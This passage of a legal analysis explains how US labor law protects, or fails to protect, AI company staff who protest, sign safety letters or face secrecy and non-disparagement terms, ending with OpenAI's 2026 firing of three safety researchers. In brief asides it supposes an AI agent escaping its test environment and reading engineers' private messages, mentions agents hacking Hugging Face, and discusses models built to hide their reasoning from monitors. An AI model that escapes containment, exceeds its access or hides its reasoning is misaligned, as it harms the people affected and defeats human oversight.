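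There are some exceptions for unsafe working conditions, as the ambulance crew's case showed. Section 502 of the Act also provides that employees are not striking if they stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" at their place of employment. Researchers could probably rely on this to refuse to handle dangerous bacteria in a laboratory with a broken safety cabinet. Section 502 wouldn't cover refusing to train a model because of what the model might do to the public after release.

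Staff who want to avoid certain projects would be safer asking for that right before they refuse any work. A joint request for a policy that lets people decline military work has a good claim to protection because it concerns how the company assigns its employees. If the company says no, they can all stop work completely until it reconsiders, but they can't decline only the military work while drawing full pay.

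### Occupying an office

Employees lose protection if they seize their employer's property. In *Fansteel* (1939), the Supreme Court ruled against sit-down strikers who had occupied two of their company's buildings for nine days. But employees don't have to leave the premises the moment they stop working. According to Strom's *The NLRB Can Do Better When It Comes to Protecting Work Stoppages*, the question since then has been when a stoppage to present grievances becomes an improper seizure.

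The Board set out ten factors for answering it in *Quietflex* (2005), a case about workers who refused to leave their company's parking lot until a sheriff's deputy told them to go. They lost. As Judge Sentelle (2015), in *Fortuna Enterprises, LP v. National Labor Relations Board*, listed them, the factors are:

1. why the employees stopped working
2. whether they were peaceful
3. whether they interfered with production or kept the employer from its property
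4. whether they had an adequate opportunity to take their grievances to management
5. whether anyone warned them to leave or face discharge
6. how long the stoppage lasted
7. whether they had a union or an established grievance procedure
8. whether they stayed past the end of their shift
9. whether they tried to seize the employer's property
10. why the employer ultimately fired them

Sentelle's case began on a May morning in 2006, when at least 70 employees gathered in the staff cafeteria of a Hilton hotel at the Los Angeles airport and asked to see a senior manager about a colleague's suspension. A supervisor told them three times to go back to work, but she and other managers kept promising to try to reach the people the employees wanted to see. The employees left after about two and a half hours. The hotel suspended 77 of them for five days.

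The Board ruled for the employees, and the D.C. Circuit upheld its decision. On the third factor, the Board considers whether protesters stop other people from doing their jobs, and doesn't count disruption caused only by the protesters' own absence. The hotel's "open door" policy for complaints weighed against the employees but did not outweigh the peaceful and limited nature of the protest.

AI researchers who waited in the company cafeteria for an hour and asked to discuss their testing deadlines with the chief executive would be in much the same position. If they occupied the chief executive's office overnight or blocked the door to a server room, they would be closer to the *Fansteel* strikers. Protesters like those who held the Google sit-ins over Project Nimbus have to argue that the law protects both their method and their subject.

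Strom considers most of the ten factors irrelevant and points out that each one gives the losing side something to appeal. The hotel case took nine years. He would let a company fire people for staying in a work area only if it had first assured them that it respected their right to strike and clearly warned them to leave.

Under the existing test, protesters are much safer if they move when asked. About 100 scaffolding workers stopped work inside a Texas refinery to demand higher pay, according to the NLRB's *Board Finds Texas Scaffolding Company Unlawfully Fired Striking Workers*. They moved to the parking lot when refinery officials asked, and an hour later to a vacant lot nearby. Their employer fired them anyway, and the Board ruled the firings illegal.

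## Confidential information and non-disparagement agreements

Signers can also lose protection by revealing information that their company is entitled to keep secret. A company can violate the Act with a secrecy rule it has never enforced, because the rule may discourage people from speaking. But even a company with an illegally broad rule can fire an engineer who posts its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) online. Under a 2011 Board decision, punishing someone under an overbroad rule is illegal only if what they did was protected, or at least touched on the concerns behind Section 7.

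### What staff may tell outsiders

Employees may discuss their pay, discipline and working conditions with each other, a union or a reporter, and an employer can't change this by calling the subject confidential. The Act protects employees much less when they disclose business information, and it usually doesn't protect them when they reveal trade secrets, which are valuable because competitors don't have them and which their owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. At an AI company, these would include model weights, training methods and probably plans for unreleased products.

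How an employee got the information also matters. In *Honeywell International, Inc.*, the NLRB judge Key (2026) explained that employees may organize using what they learn in the normal course of their work, such as their co-workers' names, but may not use their employer's private records. In a 1982 case, the Board upheld IBM's firing of an employee who had distributed the company's confidential pay guidelines, even though IBM's staff were free to tell each other what they earned. Pay is one of the most clearly protected subjects, so a researcher who leaks an internal document about a model should expect even less sympathy.

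The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover open letters, or disclosures about dangers that don't involve a suspected violation.

### An evaluation result, an incident report and a threat

Suppose four researchers who test an AI company's models are writing a public letter about their working conditions. They are considering whether to include a test result, an internal incident report and an account of a meeting.

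**The evaluation result** shows that an unreleased model gave correct advice on most of the steps in making a nerve agent. Publishing it would be very risky. The result is about the product, it could show competitors how capable the model is, and the researchers know it only because the company pays them to run its tests. They could argue that it isn't a trade secret, since no company should profit from hiding a danger. But a company may have a legitimate interest in keeping a result confidential even if it isn't a trade secret, and the Act has no exception for disclosures that serve the public.

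If the company has already published the result, the researchers can repeat it. They can also complain about how little time they had for the tests, though they should leave out the planned release date.

**The incident report** describes how an AI agent got out of its test environment and read engineers' private messages. The engineers have an obvious interest in their privacy at work, and the people who spent a weekend containing the agent can talk about their hours. They know these facts firsthand. The report probably also explains which security flaw the agent exploited, but nobody needs to publish that to complain about privacy or weekend work. The researchers should therefore describe what happened to the staff without taking the report itself.

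The employees' position would be much worse if they copied the report from a folder they had no permission to open. If the folder was open to every employee, it is unclear whether the company could punish organizers for reading what was in it. Google's settlement with its fired engineers left that question unanswered.

**The account of the meeting** is the safest to publish. Suppose a manager told the researchers that anyone who kept putting safety concerns in writing would regret it at their next performance review. The researchers can repeat this threat of discipline to a reporter without saying which model they were worried about or what its tests showed. They should be more careful if a company lawyer gave legal advice at the meeting, because the company could claim that the advice was privileged. Even then, they could probably report the manager's threat if they left out what the lawyer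 said.

A single disclosure of secret business information can give a company a lawful reason to fire someone who signed an otherwise protected letter, so companies have an incentive to look for such a disclosure. OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired in the fall of 2026 had broken its policies on sensitive information.

### Workplace rules under *Stericycle*

The current test for workplace rules comes from *Stericycle*, which the Board decided in 2023. It applies to rules that look neutral, in that they don't mention unions or group action. As Key described it, the test has two steps:

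1. The General Counsel must show that the rule has a reasonable tendency to discourage employees from using their Section 7 rights. The Board reads the rule as an employee would who depends on the job and is thinking about acting with colleagues.
2. The Board then presumes that the rule is illegal, even if a harmless reading is also reasonable. The employer can overcome this by proving that the rule serves a legitimate and substantial business interest that a narrower rule could not.

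*Stericycle* overruled the 2017 decision *Boeing*, according to the NLRB's *Board Adopts New Standard for Assessing Lawfulness of Work Rules*. Under *Boeing*, the Board had treated several types of rules as lawful largely regardless of how employers worded them.

Key applied *Stericycle* to an agreement that Honeywell, the industrial and aerospace company, required new staff to sign. Stephen Ferguson, a project manager in Ohio, signed it in 2022. The agreement barred him from disclosing confidential information, which it defined to include inventions, customer lists and marketing plans. Key did not object to keeping those secret, but the definition also included "knowledge, data, information", financial and cost data, and "the identities and competencies of Honeywell's employees".

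Key found that employees could reasonably think the vaguer terms stopped them from discussing their pay, and that the words about identities would stop them from giving a union organizer their co-workers' names. Honeywell's witness said the company kept its employees' abilities secret so that competitors wouldn't hire them away at higher salaries, but the chance of a higher salary is also a good reason for employees to want to share that information. Key accepted that Honeywell had valuable secrets, but ruled that it could have protected them with a narrower agreement.

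Honeywell's agreement also said that it did not override whistleblowers' rights, including the right to report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Key decided that this didn't make the agreement lawful, because employees wouldn't learn from it that they could do what the NLRA protects. An AI company could make the same mistake by assuring staff that they can always report catastrophic risks to the government, but not that they can talk about their pay.

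Suppose an AI company forbids staff to share "non-public information about our research, safety practices and people". Someone who works in its biology laboratory might think this covers a broken safety cabinet, because "safety practices" could mean the safety of staff or of models. The company could instead forbid sharing only model weights, training methods and unpublished test results, and state explicitly that staff may discuss their pay and working conditions. This narrower rule would very probably be lawful, because few businesses have a stronger interest in secrecy than a company whose main asset someone could copy in an afternoon.

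### Google's instruction about its antitrust case

An employer can also restrict speech with a single email. In August 2024, a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. Kent Walker, a senior executive, then told staff not to comment on the case inside or outside the company. The Alphabet Workers Union filed an NLRB charge that month, arguing that the instruction was too broad. The case could affect employees' jobs because the government might ask the court to break up the company.

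The charge ended in a settlement in spring 2025. Google agreed to tell employees that it would not stop them from discussing how its antitrust cases might affect their terms of employment. This was a success for the union, but it set no precedent, and the promise covered only discussion of the effects on employment, not, for example, an engineer's claim that Google had harmed consumers.

Similarly, an AI company that told its staff not to discuss a lawsuit over harm caused by its model would probably have to let them talk about possible layoffs, new working procedures or extra shifts. The settlement does not suggest that they could also discuss whether the model was dangerous.

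### Severance terms under *McLaren Macomb*

Companies often ask departing employees to promise not to criticize them, usually in return for money. *McLaren Macomb* (McFerran, Kaplan and colleagues, 2023) considered an offer that a Michigan hospital made to eleven employees it had permanently furloughed. To get severance pay, the employees had to keep the terms secret and never say anything to the hospital's employees or the public that could harm its image.

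The Board held that an employer violates the Act just by offering an agreement that waives Section 7 rights too broadly, whether or not the employee signs. The ban on criticism was too broad because it covered statements about labor disputes and had no time limit. The secrecy clause was too broad because it barred former employees from discussing the terms with co-workers who faced the same choice. The Board overruled two 2020 decisions, *Baylor* and *IGT*, under which such offers had usually been lawful unless the employer had also fired people illegally or otherwise coerced them.

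Honeywell's severance agreement failed this test too. It offered Ferguson four weeks' pay and permanently barred him from making any "disparaging" statement, defined as one that tended to create a negative impression, "whether true or untrue". If he broke the agreement, he would have to repay 90% of what he had received and cover Honeywell's legal costs.

The agreement did say, in bold type, that nothing in it prevented activity protected by the National Labor Relations Act. Key considered this inadequate because most workers don't know what the Act protects. In her example, a colleague asks a former employee to sign a petition to the federal workplace safety agency about unsafe conditions. Signing would be protected, but the former employee could reasonably fear that it would count as disparagement.

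The Sixth Circuit is the only appeals court known to have reviewed *McLaren Macomb*. In *McLaren Macomb v. NLRB* (September 2024), it upheld the finding against the hospital without deciding whether the Board had been right to overrule its earlier decisions. It didn't have to decide that because the hospital had also furloughed the workers and negotiated their severance without involving their union, which made the offer illegal even under the earlier decisions. The new standard therefore remained binding at the Board, as the law firm Fredrikson pointed out. No appeals court appears to have ruled on the *Stericycle* test.

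### The General Counsel's requests to overturn both rulings

Carey has asked the Board to overrule *McLaren Macomb* in a case about a radiologist, Leena Mammen. Her employer, a practice in North Carolina, had given her a $50,000 signing bonus as a loan that it would forgive over time. When she resigned in July 2023, she still owed $25,000. The practice offered to forgive this if she agreed, among other things, not to disparage it and to keep the agreement secret. She didn't sign, and filed a charge. Giannasi (2026) ruled for her in *Valley Radiology, P.A.* because, as the practice conceded, *McLaren Macomb* required it.

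In May 2026, Bandini proposed a narrower test on Carey's behalf in *Counsel for the General Counsel's Answering Brief to the Respondent's Exceptions*. A severance term would be illegal only if it explicitly waived Section 7 rights and wasn't narrowly tailored. A promise not to help other employees with their NLRB cases would still be illegal. An ordinary promise not to disparage the company would be lawful, on the theory that people who sign one understand it to be about the company's reputation, not labor disputes.

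Bandini also argued that former employees have a weaker interest in group action because they won't benefit from better conditions at their old workplace. This argument is somewhat persuasive for people who leave an AI company to warn the public. But it leaves out what current employees lose when a former colleague can't speak freely, since that colleague may be the only person who can safely tell them, or a reporter, what is wrong.

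Employers also benefit from vague drafting under the proposed test. Bandini still considered the practice's non-disparagement clause illegal, but only because its last sentence let Mammen testify in an "administrative proceeding" if a subpoena or court order required it, which implied that she couldn't volunteer information to the NLRB. Without that sentence, the clause would have restricted her at least as much, but Bandini would have considered it lawful.

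In the Honeywell case, Carey has asked the Board to overrule both decisions. Brinker, the agency's lawyer, had prosecuted Honeywell and won a ruling from Key. But in June 2026, Brinker asked the Board to reverse that ruling and find both of Honeywell's agreements lawful (*Counsel for the General Counsel's Answering Brief to Respondent's Exceptions*). Ferguson is now the only party with any reason to defend the ruling.

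Brinker argued that *Stericycle* encourages the Board to read ordinary rules in isolation, so employers can't be confident that any rule is lawful. The objection is partly fair, because Key rejected even a clause that named the Act. But an employer can reduce the uncertainty by listing what staff remain free to discuss, which Honeywell didn't do. Brinker asked for a "more balanced approach" without naming a replacement for *Stericycle*. If the Board went back to *Boeing*, AI companies would have much more freedom to write broad secrecy rules, but they probably still couldn't ban staff from talking to reporters altogether. In 2019, while *Boeing* was in force, the Board said that employees may speak to the media on their own behalf without permission.

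As of December 2026, the Board does not appear to have ruled in either case. On November 19, Legal 500 described *Stericycle* and *McLaren Macomb* as precedents that the Board had yet to replace. They may not last much longer. According to Bandini, two of the Board's three Republicans had indicated that they were open to overruling *McLaren Macomb* once they had a third vote. They have had that vote since August.

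Until then, the agency's regional offices have to apply the existing law, as Carey instructed them in August. But in February she had told them to seek prompt settlements in cases that are only about the existence of a potentially illegal rule, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis' *Top Five Labor Law Developments for February 2026*. When the Board adopts a new standard, it also usually applies it to pending cases. A researcher who files a charge over an exit agreement today might therefore have a good case under current law but lose it if the Board changes the standard before deciding.

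### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign exit agreements. According to AIWI, signers could never publicly criticize the company, reveal that the agreement existed or do anything that might damage OpenAI's finances or reputation. Bullock and Arnold noted that the ban covered even criticism based on publicly known facts. People who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, which put about 85% of his family's net worth at risk.

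Offering these terms to an ordinary employee almost certainly violated the Act under *McLaren Macomb*. They were at least as broad as the hospital's, and the secrecy clause did the kind of harm the Board had described. OpenAI seems to have used such terms since 2017, and more than 500 people may have signed them, but the terms stayed out of public view until Kokotajlo refused to sign. Current staff therefore had little chance to object together to terms the company would one day ask them to accept.

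The terms would probably have failed the more lenient *Baylor* test too. Under *Baylor*, an employer could offer a severance agreement only if it had no effect on benefits the employee had already accrued, and vested equity looks like such a benefit. OpenAI might fare better under Carey's proposed test, because a general ban on criticism that never mentions labor disputes or government agencies contains no explicit waiver of Section 7 rights. Former staff could reply that Bandini defended agreements that give people something extra for their silence, such as severance pay or a forgiven loan, while OpenAI offered to let them keep what they already owned.

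*McLaren Macomb* can help people who want to warn about AI risk even if the Act wouldn't protect the warning itself. When the Board finds a clause too broad, it normally orders the employer to stop enforcing it. The employer then can't use that clause against any criticism, including criticism of its models. But the Act might well permit a new clause that bans former staff from criticizing the employer's products and expressly allows them to discuss pay and working conditions.

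OpenAI backed down within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized and said he hadn't known that the agreements allowed the company to take back equity, although Vox reported that senior leaders including Altman had signed off on those provisions. In a memo, the company told current and former staff that it had not canceled anyone's vested equity and never would. It dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreements and released former employees from existing ones, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. AIWI counts five people who have publicly confirmed their release.

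These changes did not end staff's duty to keep OpenAI's information confidential. Kokotajlo wrote that he was "still not completely free to speak" because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined. OpenAI made the changes voluntarily and the law stayed the same, so another AI company could offer similar terms, as Bullock and Arnold pointed out.

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements illegally discouraged reports to regulators. Senator Grassley (2024) then asked OpenAI for its revised agreements and for the number of employees who had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities. The SEC has not announced any action.

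Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. After these became public in July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing the terms since June 1 and that anyone who had signed them was free to say so. Anthropic said it would not enforce existing agreements against people who raised safety concerns. This promise covers what most AI whistleblowers want to talk about, but a former employee who wants to criticize Anthropic's pay or managers would have to rely on the Act. In January 2026, Anthropic was the only company to receive full marks in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for stating clearly that such agreements can't prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored 7 out of 10, and Meta and xAI scored 0.

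### Why supervisors gain nothing

*Stericycle* and *McLaren Macomb* protect only employees' Section 7 rights, which supervisors don't have. *NY Severance Rules Persist Despite McLaren Macomb Threat* (Berman, Law360, 2026) describes the rules on severance agreements as covering "nonsupervisory employees". An AI company could give its engineers a carefully limited agreement and require its team heads to promise lifelong silence, and the NLRB could do nothing about the second agreement. Managerial employees also lack Section 7 rights, and some of them probably have the most equity to lose.

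The exception for supervisors who refuse to commit an unfair labor practice would still help a manager fired for refusing to offer ordinary employees an illegal agreement.

Other laws may help supervisors more. California's SB 53 bars developers of the most advanced AI from using contracts to stop staff who work on catastrophic risks from reporting serious dangers to the authorities or inside the company. The law doesn't exclude supervisors. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress passed it, would prevent companies from using any contract to waive the rights it creates. But neither would protect a supervisor who broke a non-disparagement agreement by signing a public letter.

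## Filing a charge and proving why someone was fired

Employers that fire people for a joint protest usually give another reason. Google cited its security policies in 2019, and OpenAI cited sensitive information in 2026. The Board's lawyers must then prove that the protest was at least part of the real reason, and they can do so only if someone files a charge in time.

### The six-month deadline

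Section 10(b) of the Act bars a complaint over anything that happened more than six months before somebody filed a charge and served a copy on the employer. For a firing, the six months normally start on the day the employer clearly tells the employee. The Board applied this rule in July 2026 in a case about the company Enright Seeding, where the charges came more than six months after clear notice (NLRB, 2026).

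Negotiating severance or appealing inside the company does not extend a fired employee's deadline for filing a charge, and neither does a government shutdown. During the 2025 shutdown, the NLRB (2025) told the public that it was extending most filing deadlines but could not extend the one for charges.

Each act by the employer has its own filing deadline. If a manager threatens a researcher in January and fires her in May, a charge filed in October covers the firing but comes too late for the threat. She can still use the threat as evidence of the manager's motive. A charge can also challenge an unlawful secrecy rule written years ago if the company still keeps it in force, because maintaining the rule is a continuing violation.

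Filing a charge is free and doesn't require a lawyer. Anyone can file, including a union, a colleague or an advocacy group, so a fired researcher doesn't have to lead the case. Section 8(a)(4) forbids employers to punish an employee for filing a charge or testifying.

### What the regional office asks for

An employee should have the evidence ready before filing, because anyone who files a charge should be prepared to present evidence within two weeks, according to Carey's *Case Handling Guidance* (2026), a memo known as GC 26-03. The office then assigns the case when an agent has time to investigate it, according to Faegre Drinker's *Sixth Circuit Rules against NLRB's Cemex Decision* (2026), so the employee may have to wait.

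The agent asks the employer for its side only once the employee's evidence suggests a *prima facie* case, meaning one that would succeed if the employer had no answer. That order is hard on an engineer who lost access to the company's chat system when he was fired. NLRB cases have almost no discovery, the stage of a civil lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents, and copying internal files on his way out could give the company a lawful reason for firing him. He can bring his own notes, public posts, the company's policies as he remembers them, and the names of colleagues who saw what happened. Those colleagues can give the agent sworn statements, which the agency normally keeps from the employer unless the colleagues testify at a trial.

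Carey also told the offices to approve any lawful settlement the parties agree on, whatever the charge alleges. A company worried about a precedent on AI warnings could therefore probably avoid one by settling at this stage. Google and Amazon settled at a later stage in their cases.

Many charges end in dismissal. In February 2026, an individual filed one with the NLRB's San Francisco office alleging retaliation for group action, and the office dismissed it in under three months, according to the *Kaiser Permanente* docket. The same office took from January 13 to September 2 to dismiss another charge, according to that charge's docket, and the person who filed it appealed to the General Counsel's office. An employee has two weeks to appeal. If the appeal fails, the claim is over, because no court can review the decision and the employee can't sue under the Act.

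The employee may still have a claim under a whistleblower law or an employment contract. Those claims have their own deadlines, which keep running while the NLRB investigates.

### How long a case takes

If the regional office does issue a complaint, the employer has 14 days to answer it. A case against a nonprofit called Civic Influencers shows how long the process can take. The complaint alleged that the nonprofit had fired four people and rescinded a fifth person's promotion in June 2024 because of group action and support for a union. According to the judge's decision, which the NLRB published, the General Counsel issued the complaint in November 2025, seventeen months after the firings, and an administrative law judge heard the case in March 2026, almost two years after them.

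After the judge rules, each side has 28 days to ask the Board to change the decision. Whoever loses before the Board can then go to a federal court of appeals, which accepts the Board's findings of fact if "substantial evidence" supports them. The process can take years. The earliest charge in a dispute at Lion Elastomers, a Texas rubber manufacturer, dates from December 2016, according to the docket for the NLRB's *Lion Elastomers LLC*. In September 2026 the Board sent the case back to a judge.

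### The *Wright Line* test

Most firing cases turn on a test from *Wright Line*, which the Board decided in 1980. Mondaq's *Back To Wright Line* sets out what the General Counsel must show first:

1. The employee took part in activity that the Act protects.
2. The employer knew about it.
3. It was a substantial or motivating reason for the firing.

If the General Counsel proves all three, the employer can still win by proving that it would have fired the employee anyway, not just that it *could* have.

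The Supreme Court approved this test in *Transportation Management* (1983). Sam Santillo, a bus driver in Massachusetts, had talked to the Teamsters about a union. His supervisor found out, called him two-faced and promised to get even. The company soon fired him, saying he had left the keys in his bus and taken unauthorized breaks. Santillo had left the keys, but other drivers often did the same, and the company normally gave written warnings before it fired anyone. It therefore couldn't show that it would have fired him if he had never talked to a union. The Court thought it fair for an employer with both legal and illegal motives to bear the risk that they can't be separated.

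In 2019, the Board said that an employer's general hostility to group action doesn't automatically prove the third element, because there must be some link between that hostility and the particular firing.

For AI staff, the first element may well be the hardest to prove. An employer that lies about why it fired someone violates this part of the Act only if the real reason was protected activity. Suppose a lab fires a researcher for warning that its model could help terrorists, but says she was bad at her job. If her warning had nothing to do with working conditions, she can lose even if she proves that the lab lied.

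### Signs of a false reason

Employers rarely confess, so the Board infers motives from the circumstances. These facts tend to suggest that the official reason is a pretext:

- The firing came soon after the protest, or soon after the employer learned of it.
- The managers who made the decision had complained about the protest or threatened the people in it.
- Other employees broke the same rule and kept their jobs.
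- The employer skipped its usual warnings, or never asked the employee for an explanation.
- It enforced a rule that it had ignored until the protest.
- It gave one reason at the meeting, another in public and a third at trial.
- The stated reason is simply untrue.

If the Board finds that the employer's stated reason is false, or that the employer didn't rely on it, the defense fails and the Board doesn't need to weigh anything further.

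Timing alone is fairly weak evidence. A company that discovers a leak just after a protest will investigate it then, whether or not the protest bothered anyone. Lawyers also know what the Board looks for, so a well-advised company will have records that support the firing whatever its motive was. Mondaq, for example, advises employers to document the specific misconduct separately from the protest and to avoid wording that suggests frustration with union activity. How the company treated other people who broke the same rule is harder to disguise afterwards, so it is some of the best evidence an employee can find.

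The Board may reverse a judge's finding of pretext. In March 2026, its Republican members did so in the case of Andrea Roe, a radiology technician at a New York hospital, almost four years after the judge ruled, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Labor Board Backs Hospital Firing Despite Protected Activity* (2026). They concluded that the hospital would have fired Roe regardless of her role in a union drive. The Third Circuit reopened *Miller Plastic* on the same issue.

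### When a protester loses their temper

Until 2020, when an employee behaved badly during the protest itself, the Board asked whether the behavior was bad enough for the employee to lose the Act's protection. It used different tests for confrontations with managers, social media posts and picket lines. For confrontations, it weighed where the argument took place, what it was about, how bad the outburst was and whether the employer had provoked it by breaking the law. In *General Motors* (2020), the Board replaced all of these tests with *Wright Line*. The employer now wins if it would have imposed the same discipline for the same behavior in any other setting.

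The Board abandoned *General Motors* in 2023 and returned to it on September 23, 2026, both times in decisions about Lion Elastomers. At a safety meeting in July 2017, a union representative at the company repeatedly questioned a manager about safety and overtime. When a colleague got up to leave, he said, "We don't need you anyway." He later accused the manager of not doing his job, and each man asked whether the other was calling him a liar, according to Legal 500's *NLRB Revives General Motors Test For Distinguishing Protected Activity And "Abusive" Conduct* (2026). The company disciplined him soon after the meeting and eventually fired him. The Board first ruled for him under the older test.

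The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, then sent the case back for the Board to consider *General Motors*. The Board overruled *General Motors* instead. In 2024 the court vacated that decision because the Board had gone beyond the court's instructions and hadn't let the company argue the point. The Republican majority reasoned in 2026 that vacating the decision had also undone the overruling, so *General Motors* was still the law.

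One National Law Review article reports the vote as 3–1, and another from the National Law Review (2026) reports it as 2–1. The better description is 3–1, because all three Republicans agreed on the outcome and David Prouty, the only Democrat, dissented. The 2–1 count probably leaves out the chairman, James Murphy, who wrote a separate concurrence, as Mondaq's *Flip-Flop* reports. According to the National Law Review's *Employee Misconduct*, Murphy declined to say whether a 2024 decision, *Intertape Polymer*, had separately overruled *General Motors*, which leaves a small opening for an employee who wants the older tests back.

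Prouty objected that the Board normally keeps applying its own precedents until the Supreme Court rejects them, even if one appeals court disagrees. He wrote that the majority's approach "permits a single court decision to undo years of administrative work". He seems right that the same reasoning could be used against other precedents. The Third Circuit vacated the order in *Miller Plastic* too, so the new majority might try to revive the stricter rule on lone speakers in the same way. That court did not dispute the Board's finding that Vincer acted for a group, however.

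Employers' lawyers differ on whether the decision signals more reversals. Bass, Berry & Sims' *NLRB Restores Employer-Friendly Discipline Standard For Worker Outbursts* (2026) reports that they widely expect it to be the first of a series. In Legal 500's *NLRB Returns To Mixed-Motive Standard For Punishment Of Employee Misconduct* (2026), another firm warns against assuming so, because the Board relied mostly on procedure and didn't affirmatively embrace *General Motors*.

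The change matters to AI staff mainly because they do so much of their arguing on internal chat and X, which *General Motors* covers. If an engineer calls a vice president a liar in a thread about unpaid weekend work, the company can fire him if it would also have fired him for saying it in a thread about office parking. It would have trouble proving this if its best-known scientists regularly insult each other in public and keep their jobs.

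### When the accusation is mistaken

Employers sometimes fire a protester because of an honest but false belief. The Supreme Court considered such a case in *NLRB v. Burnup & Sims* (1964). Two employees were recruiting colleagues for a union when one of those colleagues told a superintendent that the two had threatened to use dynamite if the union didn't get in. The company believed him and fired them both. The Board found they had never made the threat.

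The Court ruled for the two employees even though the company had acted in good faith. An employer that knows an employee was engaged in protected activity violates Section 8(a)(1) by firing them over a false accusation of misconduct during that activity. The Court reasoned that employees would be afraid to take part in protected activity if a false accusation could cost them their jobs. At trial, the employer first has to show that it honestly believed the accusation. The General Counsel then has to prove that the accusation was false.

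This rule is much better for employees than *Wright Line*, because it doesn't require a bad motive and the Board can't overrule it. But it applies only if the supposed misconduct was part of the protected activity. For example, *Burnup & Sims* applies if a company wrongly believes that an engineer attached a secret test result to a draft letter about working conditions. If the company instead wrongly believes that he sold the result to a competitor, *Wright Line* applies, and an honest mistake is a defense.

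### OpenAI's account and the researchers' account

OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation syndicated in the Hindustan Times, the events began with a September 1 article in The Information about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that reveals less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry, and its security officers called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. About a week later, OpenAI fired the three in separate meetings, all at 2 p.m.

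OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It also alleged a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the company added on October 9 that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that the violations happened more than once and were not limited to work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ.

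All three deny that they shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies being the source of any confidential leak to The Information. The researchers say that OpenAI gave them no written explanation, and the spoken ones they report are different for each of them:

- **Korbak** says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked the company Hugging Face. He was OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation, and wrote that "talking to METR was my job".
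- **Balesni** says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about a safety proposal, and took company secrets out before sharing it.
- **Wang** says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access. She then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

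### What the three did before the firing

Most of the researchers' publicly known conduct before the firing concerns AI safety, so the first element of *Wright Line* will be very hard for them to satisfy.

Wang had signed Pacing the Frontier, which was plainly group action, but the argument that it was mutual aid is weak. According to Mowshowitz, Wang counted 1,385 other signers. In August, Balesni and some colleagues proposed in writing that AI companies agree not to pursue designs that prevent people from reading a model's reasoning. That was also group action, but it aimed to influence a product, and the agency's lawyers treated such efforts as outside the Act in their Microsoft memo. Korbak had argued inside OpenAI that METR might not get enough access, and had spent months warning about losing the ability to monitor AI agents. Nothing public shows whether he acted with colleagues or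 alone.

On September 10, Balesni posted on X that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone, and the next day Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", as The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports. These posts look like individual opinions about the public good.

The researchers' best argument might be that a model's written reasoning is a tool they need for their work. People whose job is to monitor AI systems can't do it properly if the company builds systems whose reasoning nobody can read, much as the ambulance crew in *Parr Lance* couldn't work properly without the required equipment. The comparison is imperfect because the crew also risked professional and legal trouble, and the researchers didn't.

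Korbak says he believes OpenAI fired him for raising safety concerns. Even if he proved that, he might lose under the NLRA, and a whistleblower law might fit his account better. To win before the Board, he would probably need evidence that hasn't come out yet, such as messages in which he and his colleagues complained about workloads or discipline, or asked for clear rules on contact with auditors.

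Talking to METR is also awkward evidence of protected activity. The more convincingly Korbak shows that it was his job, the stronger the evidence that OpenAI's stated reason was false. But an employee carrying out a company assignment isn't obviously joining with co-workers to protest.

### Motive at OpenAI

If the researchers could identify protected activity, it would be fairly easy to prove that OpenAI knew about it. They had posted under their own names. Balesni had also shared a link to Greenblatt's earlier version of the proposal with a company Slack channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, and had discussed his own version with a board member and a senior executive.

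The evidence on motive is mixed. OpenAI fired three outspoken colleagues at the same hour, within weeks of their posts, and gave them no written reasons, which helps the researchers' case. Wang says that OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email, but the company's spokeswoman told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself. The Board might see that as a change of explanation, though OpenAI could answer that it objected to something else she did with the email, which she denies doing.

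OpenAI can point out that the leak was real and that any company in its position would have investigated it. Hundreds of its employees had also signed Pacing the Frontier, which the company supported, and nearly all of them apparently kept their jobs. OpenAI's lawyers would certainly quote Korbak, who wrote on September 11 that he was "very happy" to be allowed to criticize the company.

How OpenAI treated other staff would probably decide the question. Investigators questioned staff besides these three. If some of them had also used Signal with outsiders and OpenAI only warned them, its defense would look weak. If OpenAI has fired people with no interest in safety for the same thing, its defense would look strong. A written rule against Signal from before September would also help OpenAI, as would proof that the rule was enforced. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved Signal for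 such communication, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. Korbak replied that disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. The deleted messages may also have been the best evidence that the chats were harmless.

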